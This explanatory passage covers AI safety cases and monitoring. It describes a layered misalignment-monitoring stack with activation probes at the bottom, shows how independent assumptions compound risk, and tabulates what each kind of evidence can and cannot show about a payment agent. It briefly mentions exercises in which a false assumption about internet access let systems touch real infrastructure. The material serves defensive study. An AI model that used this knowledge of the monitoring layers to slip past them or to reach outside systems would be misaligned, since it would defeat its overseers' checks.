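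In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes that read a model's activations form the lowest layer of internal monitoring. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews behavior, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and people. Putting the probes at the bottom is sensible because the higher layers can filter out their false alarms.

A safety case has to combine all this evidence, and each assumption adds some risk. If it depends on five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. In the exercises that led to the PyPI incident and the others, one false assumption about internet access was enough to expose real systems. For the translation agent, the different kinds of evidence would answer different questions:

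| Evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a unit | Did the model detect a currency in this invoice? | Did that affect the payment? |
| Changing a unit | Does this signal affect this payment? | Does it do so for other invoices? |
| Testing the whole agent | How often does it pay wrongly in cases like these? | What will it do with a new kind of fraud or in a much longer run? |
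| Runtime check | Is this account on the approved list now? | Is the list correct, and is there another way to pay? |
| Formal proof | Does the tool's code refuse every unlisted account? | Do the code and the list match what the company wants? |
| Safety case | Does the evidence as a whole justify letting the agent pay? | Are the assumptions behind it true? |
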